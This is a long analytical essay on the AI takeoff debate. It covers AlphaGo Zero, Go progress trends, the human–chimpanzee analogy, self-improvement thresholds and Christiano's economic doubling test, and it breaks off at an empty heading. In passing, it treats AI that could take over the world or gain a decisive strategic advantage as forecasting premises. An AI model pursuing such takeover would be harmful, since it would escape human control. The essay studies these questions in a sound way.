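Human players had built up a large body of Go knowledge over centuries, including standard corner sequences called joseki. Yudkowsky understood Hanson to expect that the need for such knowledge would prevent rapid gains across many fields at once. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) pointed out that DeepMind had discarded all of this knowledge and built a stronger player.

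DeepMind's comparison supports Yudkowsky. The team trained a network of the same design to predict human moves. This network was stronger at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught network was beating it within 24 hours. AlphaGo Master had the same network design and learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and kept some hand-designed features. It was already rated about 1,120 points above the version that beat Lee, and AlphaGo Zero added only about 330 more. Human knowledge therefore seems to have been more unnecessary than harmful, and a better design seems to have accounted for most of the improvement. This still favours Yudkowsky, who had argued that design, or "architecture", matters a great deal.

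AlphaGo Zero learned in days, but it needed far more games than a human player does. A commenter on the post estimated that a serious player plays about 44,000 games in a lifetime, less than a hundredth of the number the program played in three days. The same commenter estimated that humanity has played about five trillion games in total, which would make the program a million times as efficient as civilisation. Other readers objected that people learn much of their Go by solving problems and discussing games, so counting games does not measure how efficiently they learn.

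Yudkowsky also pointed to DeepMind's lead. Hanson had expected useful AI to need many components from many companies, which would stop any one laboratory from getting far ahead. AlphaGo Zero was much simpler than that, yet nobody else could readily build it. Yudkowsky thought this was because Google had chips that others could not get, DeepMind had unusual expertise, or both.

DeepMind's lead was real, but it took the design of its network, called a residual network, from published Microsoft research on image recognition. Silver and colleagues found that replacing AlphaGo's older type of network with a residual one added more than 600 Elo points. DeepMind then published its own method, and others used it. By 2020 the developer of KataGo, a free Go program, thought KataGo was probably stronger than AlphaGo Zero. A laboratory that kept its method secret might have stayed ahead for longer.

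Finally, Yudkowsky stressed that Go programs had taken only two years to go from never coming close to beating a professional to being far better than any human. He attributed the speed to a better and simpler architecture and concluded that "you don't even need self-improvement to get things that look like FOOM". He had not predicted such fast progress himself, and had lost money betting against AlphaGo.

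AlphaGo Zero had a feedback loop, since better play led to better training games. But the loop improved only its play, because DeepMind's engineers had fixed the learning method in advance. Improvement also slowed, at least in Elo points. The smaller network took 36 hours to match the version that beat Lee Sedol, while the larger one took 40 days to finish about 1,450 points above that version. A very rapid rise can therefore come from a process with diminishing returns, so it is hard to infer from the rise alone that a self-improving AI would keep accelerating.

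Yudkowsky expected opponents to answer that Go is a closed system, in which a program can generate all the experience it needs, while the real world contains many facts that people took centuries to learn. He replied that people learn these facts from one another fairly quickly, so an AI might too. He suggested that anyone relying on the assumption that an AI couldn't do this should write the assumption down and watch for evidence against it.

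### Hanson's reply

Hanson answered that the dispute was still about whether a single system could outgrow the rest of the world, which would require ability across a range of tasks about as broad as the economy's. He thought average progress across those tasks had been slow, and that at past rates human-level AI might take centuries. AI has since advanced far faster than that estimate implied.

Hanson also denied that simple, general tools were new. Computers have long been superhuman at sorting lists, and linear regression predicts better than people do in many subjects. Programmers still solve most problems by combining such tools in complicated ways, and they spend most of their effort managing the complications. Hanson considered AlphaGo Zero one more such tool. He claimed that no small set of simple tools would be enough, so no team would suddenly overtake everyone by finding the last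 one.

A commenter objected that AlphaGo Zero was more than one extra tool, because it had replaced a complicated combination of tools and worked better. Hanson compared the announcement to a large terrorist attack. An attack is some evidence that attacks are getting worse, but every day without one is slight evidence that they aren't, and the two may cancel out. The comparison is fair if striking AI results arrive about as often as expected, but it doesn't answer the objection, which was about the kind of result AlphaGo Zero was.

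Another commenter asked Hanson's supporters what would convince them that AI would go foom. One of them named two things:

- a fairly confident scientific consensus that the human brain is simple and uniform
- long-run data in which AI systems become more capable without becoming more complex

Hanson called this a reasonable statement of the most relevant evidence. In a later conversation recorded by AI Impacts, he said that evidence of important architectural differences between the brains of humans and other primates would also influence his view. He also suggested tracking how many American jobs machines had taken over.

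One reader said they would doubt a foom if researchers worked hard on networks that rewrite their own design and saw no large gains. Peter McCluskey, commenting on Yudkowsky's post, had already moved towards Hanson's view of human evolution after reading Joseph Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success*. According to the book, three-year-old children do slightly worse than three-year-old chimpanzees on most parts of IQ-like tests and beat them only at social learning. McCluskey asked why a large improvement in general intelligence would be so hard to see at that age.

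Readers also disagreed about where generality comes from. One compared the mind to a toolbox, which has no single tool for building a wardrobe but can be used to build one because its tools cover enough of the smaller jobs. A defender of Yudkowsky's position expected general reasoning to arrive more or less all at once, perhaps with few useful products beforehand. Contrary to that expectation, language models became widely useful while still failing at many things people find easy.

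AlphaZero soon provided a test of how general the tool was. Commenters on Yudkowsky's post had discussed whether the method would work for chess, and one expected ordinary programs to win by searching faster. In December, DeepMind published *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), which describes a similar method for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) that uses no knowledge beyond the rules. After about a day's training, AlphaZero beat Stockfish, a leading chess program. The sceptical commenter estimated that AlphaZero had about 5,000 times as much processing power, and that Stockfish would have improved by a similar amount on comparable hardware. The calculation was rough but sensible. Chess, Go and shogi also share two features that most work lacks: both players can see everything, and the rules determine who has won.

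### Did Go break its trend?

Yudkowsky had already written in January 2016 that AlphaGo's win against Fan Hui was at least a decade ahead of the trend in computer Go, and he credited the observation to DeepMind's paper. In that paper, Silver and colleagues reported only a belief that such a win was at least a decade away. They cited three works for this, two of them from 2000 and 2002. The third is a 2014 *Wired* article in which Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, gave a similar estimate.

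Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argued in 2016 that the surprise was smaller than it looked. Nobody had surveyed experts carefully, and he and others had called Coulom too pessimistic before the match. In 2015 Michael Bowling, whose team essentially solved a form of poker, had told him that a program would play superhuman Go within five years.

Extrapolations of the trend also disagreed. In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita calculated that programs would overtake the best humans in about four years, which was only a year too early. In 2014 Bostrom wrote that programs were gaining about one amateur rank (dan) per year and might beat the world champion in about a decade. Progress had slowed between the two forecasts, so the predicted date depended on when the extrapolation was made.

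DeepMind's Elo ratings allow a rough check. One amateur dan is about 230 Elo points, so Bostrom's rate of one dan a year would be about 230 points a year.

| Program | Hardware used for play | Elo rating | Years of progress beyond Crazy Stone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone, 2015 | 32 CPUs | 1,929 | 0 |
| AlphaGo on one GPU | 48 CPUs, 1 GPU | 2,181 | 1 |
| AlphaGo on one machine | 48 CPUs, 8 GPUs | 2,890 | 4 |
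| AlphaGo on many machines, October 2015 | 1,202 CPUs, 176 GPUs | 3,140 | 5 |
| Version that beat Lee, March 2016 | 48 TPUs | 3,739 | 8 |
| AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | 4 TPUs | 5,185 | 14 |

On these figures, the program that beat Fan Hui was about five years ahead, half the figure Yudkowsky gave. But two years later AlphaGo Zero was about 14 years' progress beyond Crazy Stone, so his figure fits the whole series better than the match he was writing about. The conversion is least reliable for the strongest programs, where amateur ranks no longer apply and most of the games were between DeepMind's own programs. The one-GPU version also had less time per move than the others.

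Brundage's main point was that the old trend came from small teams with ordinary equipment. According to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, a few amateurs wrote the early programs, and at the end of 1997 the leading program, Handtalk, needed an 11-stone head start to win two games out of three against trainee professionals. DeepMind had a large staff, far more hardware and a great deal of data. Brundage thought a fair baseline should include the improvement expected from these extra resources, and that it wasn't obvious AlphaGo had beaten it.

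Hardware explains some of the jump of 2015. With a single GPU, AlphaGo was only about one dan better than Crazy Stone. But going from 8 GPUs to 176 added only 250 Elo points, so more equipment alone would not have taken it much further. Adjusting for hardware also counts against Brundage's conclusion once AlphaGo Zero, which appeared after he wrote, is included. AlphaGo Zero was far stronger than the version that beat Lee and played on a twelfth as many TPUs. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) attribute the falling hardware needs to better chips at first and to better algorithms more recently. Counting the hardware used for training would make the jump look smaller again.

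The right baseline depends on what one wants to predict. Strength per year is the better measure of whether a well-funded newcomer can suddenly pass everyone else, as one did in Go. Strength for a given amount of hardware and effort is better for judging whether the underlying ideas improved suddenly. The smooth progress before then gave little warning of either. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* quotes Grace's 2013 report, which covered six areas, including Go, and found that improvements tended to be small and fairly steady.

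People who expected a gradual takeoff could also argue that earlier Go programs were easy to overtake because there was little money in Go, so hardly anyone had invested in it. In a later LessWrong discussion, one commenter replied that few groups were aiming directly at AGI either, and that DeepMind was by far the best funded of them. That worry was reasonable at the time, but several companies now spend enormous sums on general AI, so a newcomer could no longer get ahead just by being the first to invest heavily.

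### Language models and the 2017 arguments

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post anticipated how developers would build general systems. The commenter wrote that most of what a person knows comes from other people, and that nobody could work out facts about China from personal experience alone. A general AI would therefore have to learn mostly from human testimony, whereas everything a Go program needs is on the board. Today's leading general systems started from human writing, so they resemble the first AlphaGo, which began with human games, more than AlphaGo Zero.

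A single network could absorb much of human knowledge in a few months of training, so the need for that knowledge did not become the barrier that Yudkowsky had asked people to write down. Training on human culture thus gave AI a quick start in many fields at once.

Developers later added reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good results. It works especially well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, much as the rules of Go determine the winner. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning without human-written examples of reasoning, but it started from a network that DeepSeek had trained on human text. The approach behind AlphaGo Zero has become an important part of general AI, but developers have not used it to replace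 human knowledge as DeepMind did in Go.

In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), the LessWrong writer 1a3orn compared the two men's older predictions with what had happened since and judged that Hanson had probably done a little better. Yudkowsky was right that Cyc, a huge hand-entered database of facts, would lead nowhere, while Hanson had thought it promising. Hanson was right that AI designs would converge and that improvements would spread easily between projects. Yudkowsky had also guessed that a desktop computer from 1996 might be enough to run a roughly human-level mind. But the computing power used for training doubled about every six months between 2012 and 2020, and 1a3orn thought this growth was nearly always key to better performance.

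The test that Hanson accepted in 2017, whether AI could become more capable without becoming more complex, is harder to score. Neither Hanson nor the supporter who proposed it said whether to measure a network before or after training, and a commenter pointed out that year that an untrained network and the same network after ten million games of Go are different objects. The program that defines a large language model is short, and developers have used much the same design for models of very different ability, so by that measure the evidence favours Yudkowsky. But a trained model also contains billions of learned numbers, which hold the kind of detail that Hanson thought a capable mind would need.

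## Why would weaker AI transform the world before AGI arrives?

Hanson expected gradual progress partly because he thought a capable mind needs a great deal of detailed content. In February 2018 Paul Christiano argued for a slow takeoff without relying on that claim. He told a reader of his blog essay "Takeoff Speeds" that he disagreed with many of Hanson's more detailed views and thought they distracted from the strongest part of the case. His own argument is short:

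1. Before anyone builds an extremely intelligent AI, someone will probably build one that is slightly worse.
2. The slightly worse AI would transform the world almost as much, with growth almost as fast and military power almost as great.
3. People will see such systems coming, invest heavily in them and use them.
4. So by the time extremely intelligent AI arrives, weaker AI will already have changed the world.

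Christiano thought the first two premises had held up very well in the history of technology. Nuclear weapons were the biggest exception he knew of. He wrote that he would find the case for a fast takeoff fairly convincing if its arguments were anywhere near as strong as those for expecting a jump from nuclear weapons.

The argument also depends on the slightly worse AI arriving well before the better one. A cruder system that appeared only a week earlier would have too little time to transform the world. Christiano expected a gap of years, and his doubling test for a slow takeoff incorporates that expectation.

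Christiano's "slow" takeoff therefore means that AI has larger effects sooner. In a fast takeoff, as he described it, economic growth goes from 3 percent a year to 3,000 percent without stopping at 30 percent, and life looks ordinary until shortly before the leap. In a slow takeoff, growth passes through 30 percent on the way. If both takeoffs reach superintelligence in the same year, AI will have changed the world more in the slow one at any date before then. He thought this mattered for safety work because other researchers were planning for a world much like 2018 in which one project was about to take control, while he was planning for a world already in upheaval.

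Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) went through the essay section by section in a recorded chat, and Yudkowsky called this framing disingenuous. Slow-takeoff and fast-takeoff worlds need not reach superintelligence in the same year, and people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect AI's large effects to come later. Christiano was counting back from superintelligence, while Yudkowsky was counting forward from 2021.

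Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, thought the disagreement was about the second premise. In the comments on the essay, he wrote that MIRI and Christiano disagreed less about months versus years than about whether AGI would be preceded by systems nearly as good at everything that matters strategically. He often summarised MIRI's position as the claim that AGI would destroy or save the world within five years of its invention, which is not far from the few years that Christiano expected a takeoff to last. Bensinger suggested two milestones that matter strategically. The first is an AI that can match an average engineer in at least one messy, real scientific field, and the second is an AI that can stop anyone else from deploying a rival. A system could be excellent at translation and still be no help in reaching either milestone.

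### Humans and chimpanzees

Christiano thought the difference between humans and chimpanzees was the best argument against his view. Yudkowsky estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the human brain's machinery but less than 10 percent of the human effect on the world. The second premise fails for apes, since they achieved almost nothing with slightly worse brains. If AI develops the same way, the last system before AGI may be comparable to a chimpanzee and have little practical use.

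Christiano replied that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness. A chimpanzee's survival depends very little on inventing technology, doing science or building up culture, so simple changes might have made chimpanzees far better at all three. The traits that selection favours can also change quickly as an animal and its surroundings change. Natural selection does not favour traits for their future benefits. It also acts mostly on individuals, who gain little from teaching the next generation, even though a group that accumulates knowledge will overwhelm one that doesn't.

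From this he concluded that whatever a process optimises tends to improve smoothly, while everything else can change abruptly. Evolution wasn't optimising for usefulness, so usefulness jumped. AI developers will optimise for it, so he expected it to rise steadily. An AI at the chimpanzee stage would be very different from a chimpanzee because it would have been trained to do useful work. He thought that such a system, dropped into the world of 2018, would almost certainly give its owner a decisive strategic advantage.

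He added that the probability of this explanation limits how much anyone can learn from the human case. Suppose someone gives a one-in-four chance that intelligence naturally improves in jumps, and thinks that if it improves smoothly, shifting selection still had a one-in-three chance of producing the jump to humans. Seeing the jump can then at most triple the odds, which raises the one-in-four chance to one in two. Yudkowsky answered that a theory often doesn't deserve a high prior probability if it explains away the few awkward facts we have. In the same example, if shifting selection had only a one-in-twenty chance of producing the jump, seeing it could raise the one-in-four chance to 87 percent. Neither man estimated how likely shifting selection was to produce the jump.

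In 2018 a commenter raised the harder case of John von Neumann, whose brain was about the same size as an average person's but who was much better at developing technology. Christiano thought his reply covered this case too, though less well, because evolution came closer to selecting humans for technical ability than it did chimpanzees. He then tried an analogy with running. Finishing times in one half-marathon had a standard deviation of more than 10 percent, so a runner four standard deviations above the average is about 50 percent faster. Each 50 percent gain in the land speed record had taken about eight years. Information technology improves roughly ten times as fast as other industry, so an average person and von Neumann would be only about 0.8 years apart. Christiano posted these figures but remarked that they seemed to undermine his own point and that the analogy now struck him as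 a poor one.

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), Richard Ngo examined Christiano's reply about evolution, focusing on culture because intellectual work depends so heavily on absorbing what other people know. He split the argument into two claims. He gave a 50 percent chance that there are simple changes that would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30 percent chance that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AIs.

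Chimpanzees have good memories and fairly good social skills, but no other animal has anything like a simple language, not even parrots, which can pronounce words. Ngo gave rough probabilities that each of three explanations is the most important:

- Culture is of little use to an animal whose other mental abilities are well below the human level (40 percent).
- Culture would be useful, but natural selection does not directly favour it in such animals (45 percent).
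- Culture is too complex for such animals to acquire (15 percent).

Only the explanation from natural selection fits Christiano's reply well. If culture is useless below some level of ability, it may become valuable abruptly. Ngo cited experiments by Lewis and Laland on how accurately learners copy a skill. If each learner copies it correctly with probability p, the skill survives for 1/(1 − p) steps on average. That is 10 steps at 90 percent accuracy, 20 at 95 percent and 100 at 99 percent. Slow improvements in a species' memory or attention could therefore make culture suddenly useful. And if culture was too complex to evolve until other abilities were in place, AI developers might likewise be able to add important skills quickly once their systems had the prerequisites.

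Ngo also had doubts about the explanation from natural selection. Language needs a speaker and a listener, and it gives the speaker chances to lie, so it is hard for selection on individuals to favour it. But altruism faces similar obstacles, and chimpanzees show some. Ngo still considered this explanation the most likely, because he could imagine people breeding chimpanzees with useful cultural skills within a few thousand years.

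On the second question, he pointed out that AI researchers had overlooked big ideas before. They neglected neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published their book *Perceptrons* (1969). He also doubted that anyone who had never seen cultural learning would have predicted how much it could do for an ape. Two features of modern AI might make such oversights more costly:

- Computing power keeps growing while an insight is missing. If insights and computing power multiply each other's effects, an insight that comes late produces a larger jump than the same insight would have produced earlier.
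- An automatic training process works out most of a network's design, and people can't always specify the abilities they want from it. They may train it on whatever is easy to measure and hope that the skills generalise, as OpenAI did with GPT-3. In that case the process isn't directly optimising usefulness, even though the people are.

The second point is a good one, because predicting text is a measurable stand-in for usefulness in the same way that surviving offspring are. But developers also select for usefulness when they choose which models to build on and sell. Christiano had made this distinction in 2018, between what a single training run optimises and what the field as a whole optimises. Ngo also noted a reason for smoother progress in AI than in nature. An animal has to do everything for itself, while people can get a lot of value from an AI that is bad at parts of a job by doing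 those parts themselves.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied in the comments under Ngo's post that the answer to Ngo's first question was obviously yes, since humans had evolved. He thought the target of the optimisation was what mattered, and summed up Christiano's argument as "evolution wasn't trying, not that it was dumb". He would expect continuous progress even if people were as bad at optimising as evolution is, as long as they kept judging AI systems by how useful they are.

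Shah compared evolution to a physics student who takes up abstract algebra late, to understand general relativity, and learns it quickly because they already know so much mathematics from physics. The student's skill at algebra jumps suddenly, while their skill at physics rises steadily. It would be odd to say that the student had been overlooking algebra for years.

Ngo replied with a thought experiment in which people breed monkeys for progress towards a technological civilisation until they get one. He asked whether the monkeys' progress would be much smoother than ours was. Shah thought it would, at least if the breeders could reward early signs of intelligence and culture. Ngo leaned slightly the other way. Nobody can run this experiment, but it is a cleaner test than the original question because the breeders want what AI developers want.

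Another reader in the same thread asked why Ngo had moved only a little towards fast takeoff. Ngo's own figures give Christiano a 15 percent chance of being right (0.5 × 0.3) if Christiano needs a yes to both questions. Someone then pointed out that a yes to the first question also helps the case for fast takeoff, because if a simple change could transform an ape, one might also transform a neural network. The reader agreed that this was a problem. Ngo explained that he was by then several levels deep in one sub-argument, and that each level left less room for changing his mind about the original claim.

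If no simple change would have made chimpanzees more useful, usefulness itself seems to have a threshold. If simple changes would have worked, Christiano's argument still depends on developers finding the equivalent changes in AI early, while the rest of the system is weak.

Yudkowsky's 2021 rejoinder concentrated on those simple changes. He agreed that evolution was not selecting for generality and that progress should look at least somewhat different when people select for it. But he argued that the existence of humans shows "there are in fact ways to eat whole swaths of domains at once," and that a small change in design can be enough. Building a nuclear power station takes physics, chemistry and metallurgy, and natural selection never trained any animal in these. It added a fairly small number of genes to an ape, for purposes such as chipping stone axes and outwitting rivals, and the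 resulting brain could learn all three subjects.

Yudkowsky accused Christiano of arguing from ignorance. In his view, Christiano's essay shows that AI might differ from evolution, then returns to smooth progress as the default without describing the curve that would make AI progress smooth. The complaint is fair, since the essay offers no model of how a brain's design turns into ability. However, Christiano had already said that small changes to a chimpanzee could have large effects. The two disagreed about the order in which AI systems would arrive. Christiano expected developers to reach widely useful systems years before one that could transform everything, and Yudkowsky saw no reason why they must.

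Yudkowsky granted that gradient descent, which trains neural networks through many small adjustments, fit Christiano's view somewhat better than evolution did. GPT-3 could handle many kinds of writing tasks, though he judged it less intelligent than a chimpanzee. He thought such systems learned shallow patterns from huge amounts of data, and that there was something deeper that developers had not yet found.

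The human jump may also have had a cause that AI development lacks. Evolution created brains that learn faster than genes change. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope disputes that training will similarly create something inside an AI that gains abilities much faster than training can supply them. He attributes the human jump to culture, which let people pass on what they learned in a lifetime and so made progress orders of magnitude faster than natural selection. He expects no comparable change of speed in AI, though AIs might still accelerate progress by doing AI research or seeking out their own training data. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* objects that, on Pope's account, humans made their jump through these same mechanisms. Pope's comparison of speeds still holds, since human researchers already learn from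 one another, but it doesn't establish how much faster AIs would progress.

### Thresholds of generality

Some people expected a jump when AI became general, meaning that it could learn to do anything given enough time. Christiano thought they were picturing a weak AI as a human with a handicap that shrinks until it disappears. He argued that if generality is extremely valuable, designers will give up speed or low cost to get it early, so the first general systems will be slow, expensive and not very clever. One commenter restated this as a claim that the best achievable combinations of generality, speed and cost improve slowly, so the best available AI should not improve in one leap. Christiano confirmed that this was what he meant.

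Another commenter argued that an AI would break the pattern if it could pursue goals in any field, learn whatever subject seemed most important, and design AI. Christiano asked why the ability to learn anything should arrive all at once. He expected later systems to learn faster and to learn more complex things, without suddenly becoming able to learn everything.

Yudkowsky found it very plausible that AI would become general while still weaker than humans, but he denied that it would stay weak for years. A project with an exciting result could put a hundred times as much computing power into it. The system would also start with skills that early humans lacked, such as exact arithmetic and writing code at the level of Codex, a programming model OpenAI released in 2021. Christiano's trade-offs explain why the first general AI would be poor, but they don't show much about how long it would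 remain so.

### Self-improvement

Christiano answered the argument from recursive self-improvement as he had the others, by arguing that an AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before one that is great at it. In 2021 he said he expected AI to make the whole field of AI research move twice as fast at some point. The next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. A steadily improving AI should overtake human researchers when it is about as fast as they are, so its abilities would then be doubling in about a year. He saw no reason for it to overtake the researchers only once it could double its abilities in ten seconds.

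Christiano's slow takeoff is still very fast. If the doublings keep halving in length, as in Yudkowsky's Moore's law example, growth becomes infinite within twelve months. Christiano's scenario also ends in an explosion, but he disagreed with Yudkowsky about what happens before it.

Yudkowsky replied with an example from his 2013 paper, a nuclear pile, which behaves very differently when its multiplication factor, k, is 1.001 than when it is 0.999. Similarly, a small improvement could make the difference between an AI that stalls and one that takes off.

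The pile analogy supports Christiano in one respect. Below the threshold, each new neutron leads to a total of 1/(1 − k) neutrons before its line dies out, which is 10 when k is 0.9 and 1,000 when k is 0.999. Similarly, an AI just short of sustained self-improvement would already be multiplying its developers' efforts many times, and they would notice, but they might not have long to act. Yudkowsky objected that Christiano's "before" could mean five days as easily as five years, and guessed that a mediocre self-improver might precede a great one by a month.

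Readers in 2018 had already discussed what happens just before the threshold. One thought that self-improvement should at least change the shape of the growth curve. Another imagined an AI reasoning that it runs on TPUs and should therefore design better ones. By the time an AI could think of this, people would already be working as hard as they could on better TPUs, with help from slightly less general AIs. On this view, the easiest improvements would be gone before the AI joined the effort.

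### From training to use

A neural network can go from useless to excellent during a few days of training. Christiano thought AGI should therefore be compared with the best system that someone could have trained six months earlier, rather than with the same network at the start of its training. He argued that if it is worth raising a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, it was almost certainly worth raising half as much six months earlier to train one that could merely transform it, because the investors would earn enormous profits for half a year.

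Yudkowsky answered that evolution had also produced *Homo erectus*, a slightly worse human, before humans. He thought the investment argument works only if every threshold has already been ruled out, so that half the training gives something like half the result. The argument also assumes that developers can make their most powerful systems do what they want, and that investors know in advance roughly what their money will buy.

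Christiano also considered whether AGI might appear as a by-product of other work before anybody had invested in it, but he expected people to see it coming. Yudkowsky agreed that a project would have to aim for AGI, but he expected the first AGI to be a research prototype far ahead of anything on sale. If so, heavy investment would not prevent a jump, because the public would still be using products based on much older research. Christiano thought the delay between invention and use would shrink gradually, from the slow deployment of AI in 2018 to the quick deployment of very powerful AI. Yudkowsky thought regulation would hold back the systems in between.

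A process could also speed up suddenly when AI replaces its last few human workers. If AI does 99 percent of a job instantly and people still do the remaining 1 percent at their old speed, the whole job goes at most a hundred times as fast. Replacing those people would remove that limit. Christiano replied that by then the people would only be improving the results modestly. A firm in a hurry could already leave them out and accept slightly worse work, so removing them would change little.

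### A missing key insight

If AGI depends on one crucial idea, systems without that idea might be nearly worthless however much money people spend on them. Christiano called such an idea a "secret sauce". He thought few technologies had developed this way and that past uses of AI, the closest comparison, had depended relatively little on single insights. He asked people who expected a fast takeoff for their best historical examples.

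A commenter suggested looking at algorithms, where a better method can change how fast the work grows with the size of a problem. Sorting a million items takes about a trillion steps with a method whose steps grow with the square of the number of items, but only about 20 million with a good method, which is 50,000 times fewer. If a slow algorithm were the last obstacle to self-improving AI, the computers needed for a takeoff might already be in place when someone found a fast one. Christiano asked for an economically important example and said that even one would make him more sympathetic. The commenter could offer only an unpublished result in a niche field, and suggested that such leaps mostly occur in problems that few people care about.

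Yudkowsky's list in 2021 included fission weapons, the Wright brothers' aeroplane, AlphaGo, the transformer (the network design behind modern language models) and AlphaFold 2. He also asked where to find the earlier company that had 95 percent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's market value, or a cryptocurrency from the year before Bitcoin with a tenth of its transactions. Amazon is a weak example because it shows one firm outgrowing its competitors over many years. Bitcoin is a better one, but its early use was tiny, so even a sudden advance in ideas took years to have a large effect.

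In 2025 Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, restated the key-insight view for a world that already had useful AI. He thinks that intelligence has a fairly simple core, which large language models (LLMs) lack. His main evidence is the human cortex, a more or less uniform sheet of about 100 million repeating units that starts out random and learns from experience. People invented farming, science and rockets with this same design, unmodified, and nobody yet knows how it works. He guesses that once researchers do know, they could train an AI to human level on something like one gaming graphics card. He expects that getting from the first impressive version to superintelligence would then take them 0 to 30 person-years of work, and at most about two years. This estimate doesn't depend on the AI improving itself.

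Byrnes also explains why a cruder version would not transform the world first. LLMs can already do a great deal, so a new kind of AI will attract little money or attention until it can do things they can't. He thinks its developers will have done most of the work by then. Weaker AI could therefore be in use everywhere without being a weaker version of the AI that eventually matters. Christiano's first two premises would then not apply, because they assume that the last system before AGI is much like AGI. Byrnes adds that a smooth takeoff needs an obstacle that takes years to remove but doesn't stop the new AI from being impressive in the meantime, and he can't see what it would be.

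He answered the objection that someone would already have found such a valuable idea by noting that people could have invented wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin much earlier than they did. He also noted that the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, was still unproved when he wrote, despite a million-dollar prize. He argued that many proofs look simple in hindsight but took a lot of work to find. He expected LLMs to help in the search for the next kind of AI only in the way that a code library or a search engine helps.

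Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied with a version of Christiano's argument that does not depend on LLMs leading to AGI. Before researchers have the complete new method, they will have a less efficient one, which they can combine with LLMs or run in LLM companies' existing large data centres. He expected someone to automate large parts of AI research in this way more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. He also argued that a method with a simple core can still take a long time to develop. He thought a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern LLMs, yet they took many years of research to reach their present ability. The obstacle that would slow progress, which Byrnes could not identify, might be efficiency, because the first versions could need a thousand times as much computing as a human brain uses in a lifetime.

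Another commenter argued that because natural selection works by small steps, each of the innovations behind the human brain must have been useful when it appeared, so an AI with only some of them should be useful too. Byrnes answered that such an AI would still do nothing that LLMs could not already do. Someone else observed that the inventors of the steam engine improved it gradually from cruder engines that worked, but engineers who copy a finished one piece by piece may find that it doesn't run until they add the last piece.

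Greenblatt and Byrnes drew different conclusions from Go. Byrnes compared the new kind of AI to AlphaZero, which needed a lot of work to reach skilled human level and very little more to go far beyond it. Greenblatt estimated from AlphaGo Zero's training curve that going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one would take 30 to 300 times as much computing. He added that Go programs had taken many years to pass through the human range. Byrnes also likened LLMs to the Go programs before AlphaGo. Greenblatt replied that those programs had played quite well, so the comparison implied that LLMs would automate a substantial part of human work before the new kind of AI overtook the best people.

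## Can takeoff be measured by how fast the economy doubles?

Christiano claimed that weaker AI would transform the world first, and he chose world output as the measure of transformation. His test for a slow takeoff is whether output completes a four-year doubling before the first one-year doubling begins. He also expected an eight-year doubling before the first two-year one. The longer interval has to end before the shorter one begins because otherwise almost any one-year doubling would pass the test, since output would also have doubled over the four years that include it.

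Suppose that world output grows by 6, 12, 24 and 48 percent in successive years and then doubles in the fifth. Output has already more than doubled over the first four years, growing by 118 percent, so the takeoff is slow. If output grows by 3, 6, 12 and 24 percent in those years instead, it has grown by only 52 percent when the one-year doubling starts, and the takeoff is fast.

| Output doubles in | Annual growth needed | Compared with world growth in 2026 |
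|---|---|---|
| 8 years | 9% | 3 times |
| 4 years | 19% | 6 times |
| 2 years | 41% | 13 times |
| 1 year | 100% | 32 times |

The last column uses the International Monetary Fund's October forecast of 3.1 percent world economic growth in 2026, after 3.5 percent in 2025, reported in ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). At 3.1 percent, output doubles in about 23 years. The IMF thought the AI boom was offsetting the damage from expensive oil and gas.

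The newest American figure is higher, at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2 percent in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). An annual rate is what a quarter's growth would come to if it continued for a year, so output rose by about 1.1 percent in the three months. These rates vary a lot, and a chart in Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) shows 4 percent in the second quarter of 2025 and 0.2 percent in the fourth. The average since 1947 is 3.1 percent, according to Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), and the IMF expects 2.3 percent for 2026 as a whole. Even at a steady 4.3 percent, the American economy would need more than 16 years to double.

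A slow takeoff also takes time. If world output grows by 3.1 percent again in 2027, it would have to grow by about 25 percent a year for the next three years to complete a four-year doubling by the end of 2030.

### Has growth ever failed the test?

Researchers can apply the same test to the past by changing the time scale. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) searches for periods in which world output doubled in n years without having doubled earlier in 4n years or less. Such growth would be the historical equivalent of a fast takeoff.

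The search found two apparent cases. Output doubled in the thousand years between 4000 and 3000 BC, although every earlier doubling had taken more than 4,000 years. It also doubled in the 6,000 years between 10,000 and 4000 BC, with no record of it doubling in any earlier 24,000-year period. Because the estimates for this period are sparse, AI Impacts made a rough check and found that at the growth rate just before 10,000 BC, output would have taken about 45,000 years to double.

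The late Middle Ages came close to being a third case. World output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 and had not doubled in the 1,200 years before 1300. However, it had doubled in the 1,200 years before 1200. Output also fell between 1100 and 1300, so part of the later growth was recovery.

The Industrial Revolution is not on the list, so it passes the test, while farming, the other economic acceleration Hanson relied on, fails. Farming therefore gives people who expect a fast takeoff a precedent, but a weak one, because it rests on a handful of estimates of total economic output in prehistory. Industry is better documented and probably the closer parallel, since it happened in a world with trade, investment and written records.

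### Adding AI output to human output

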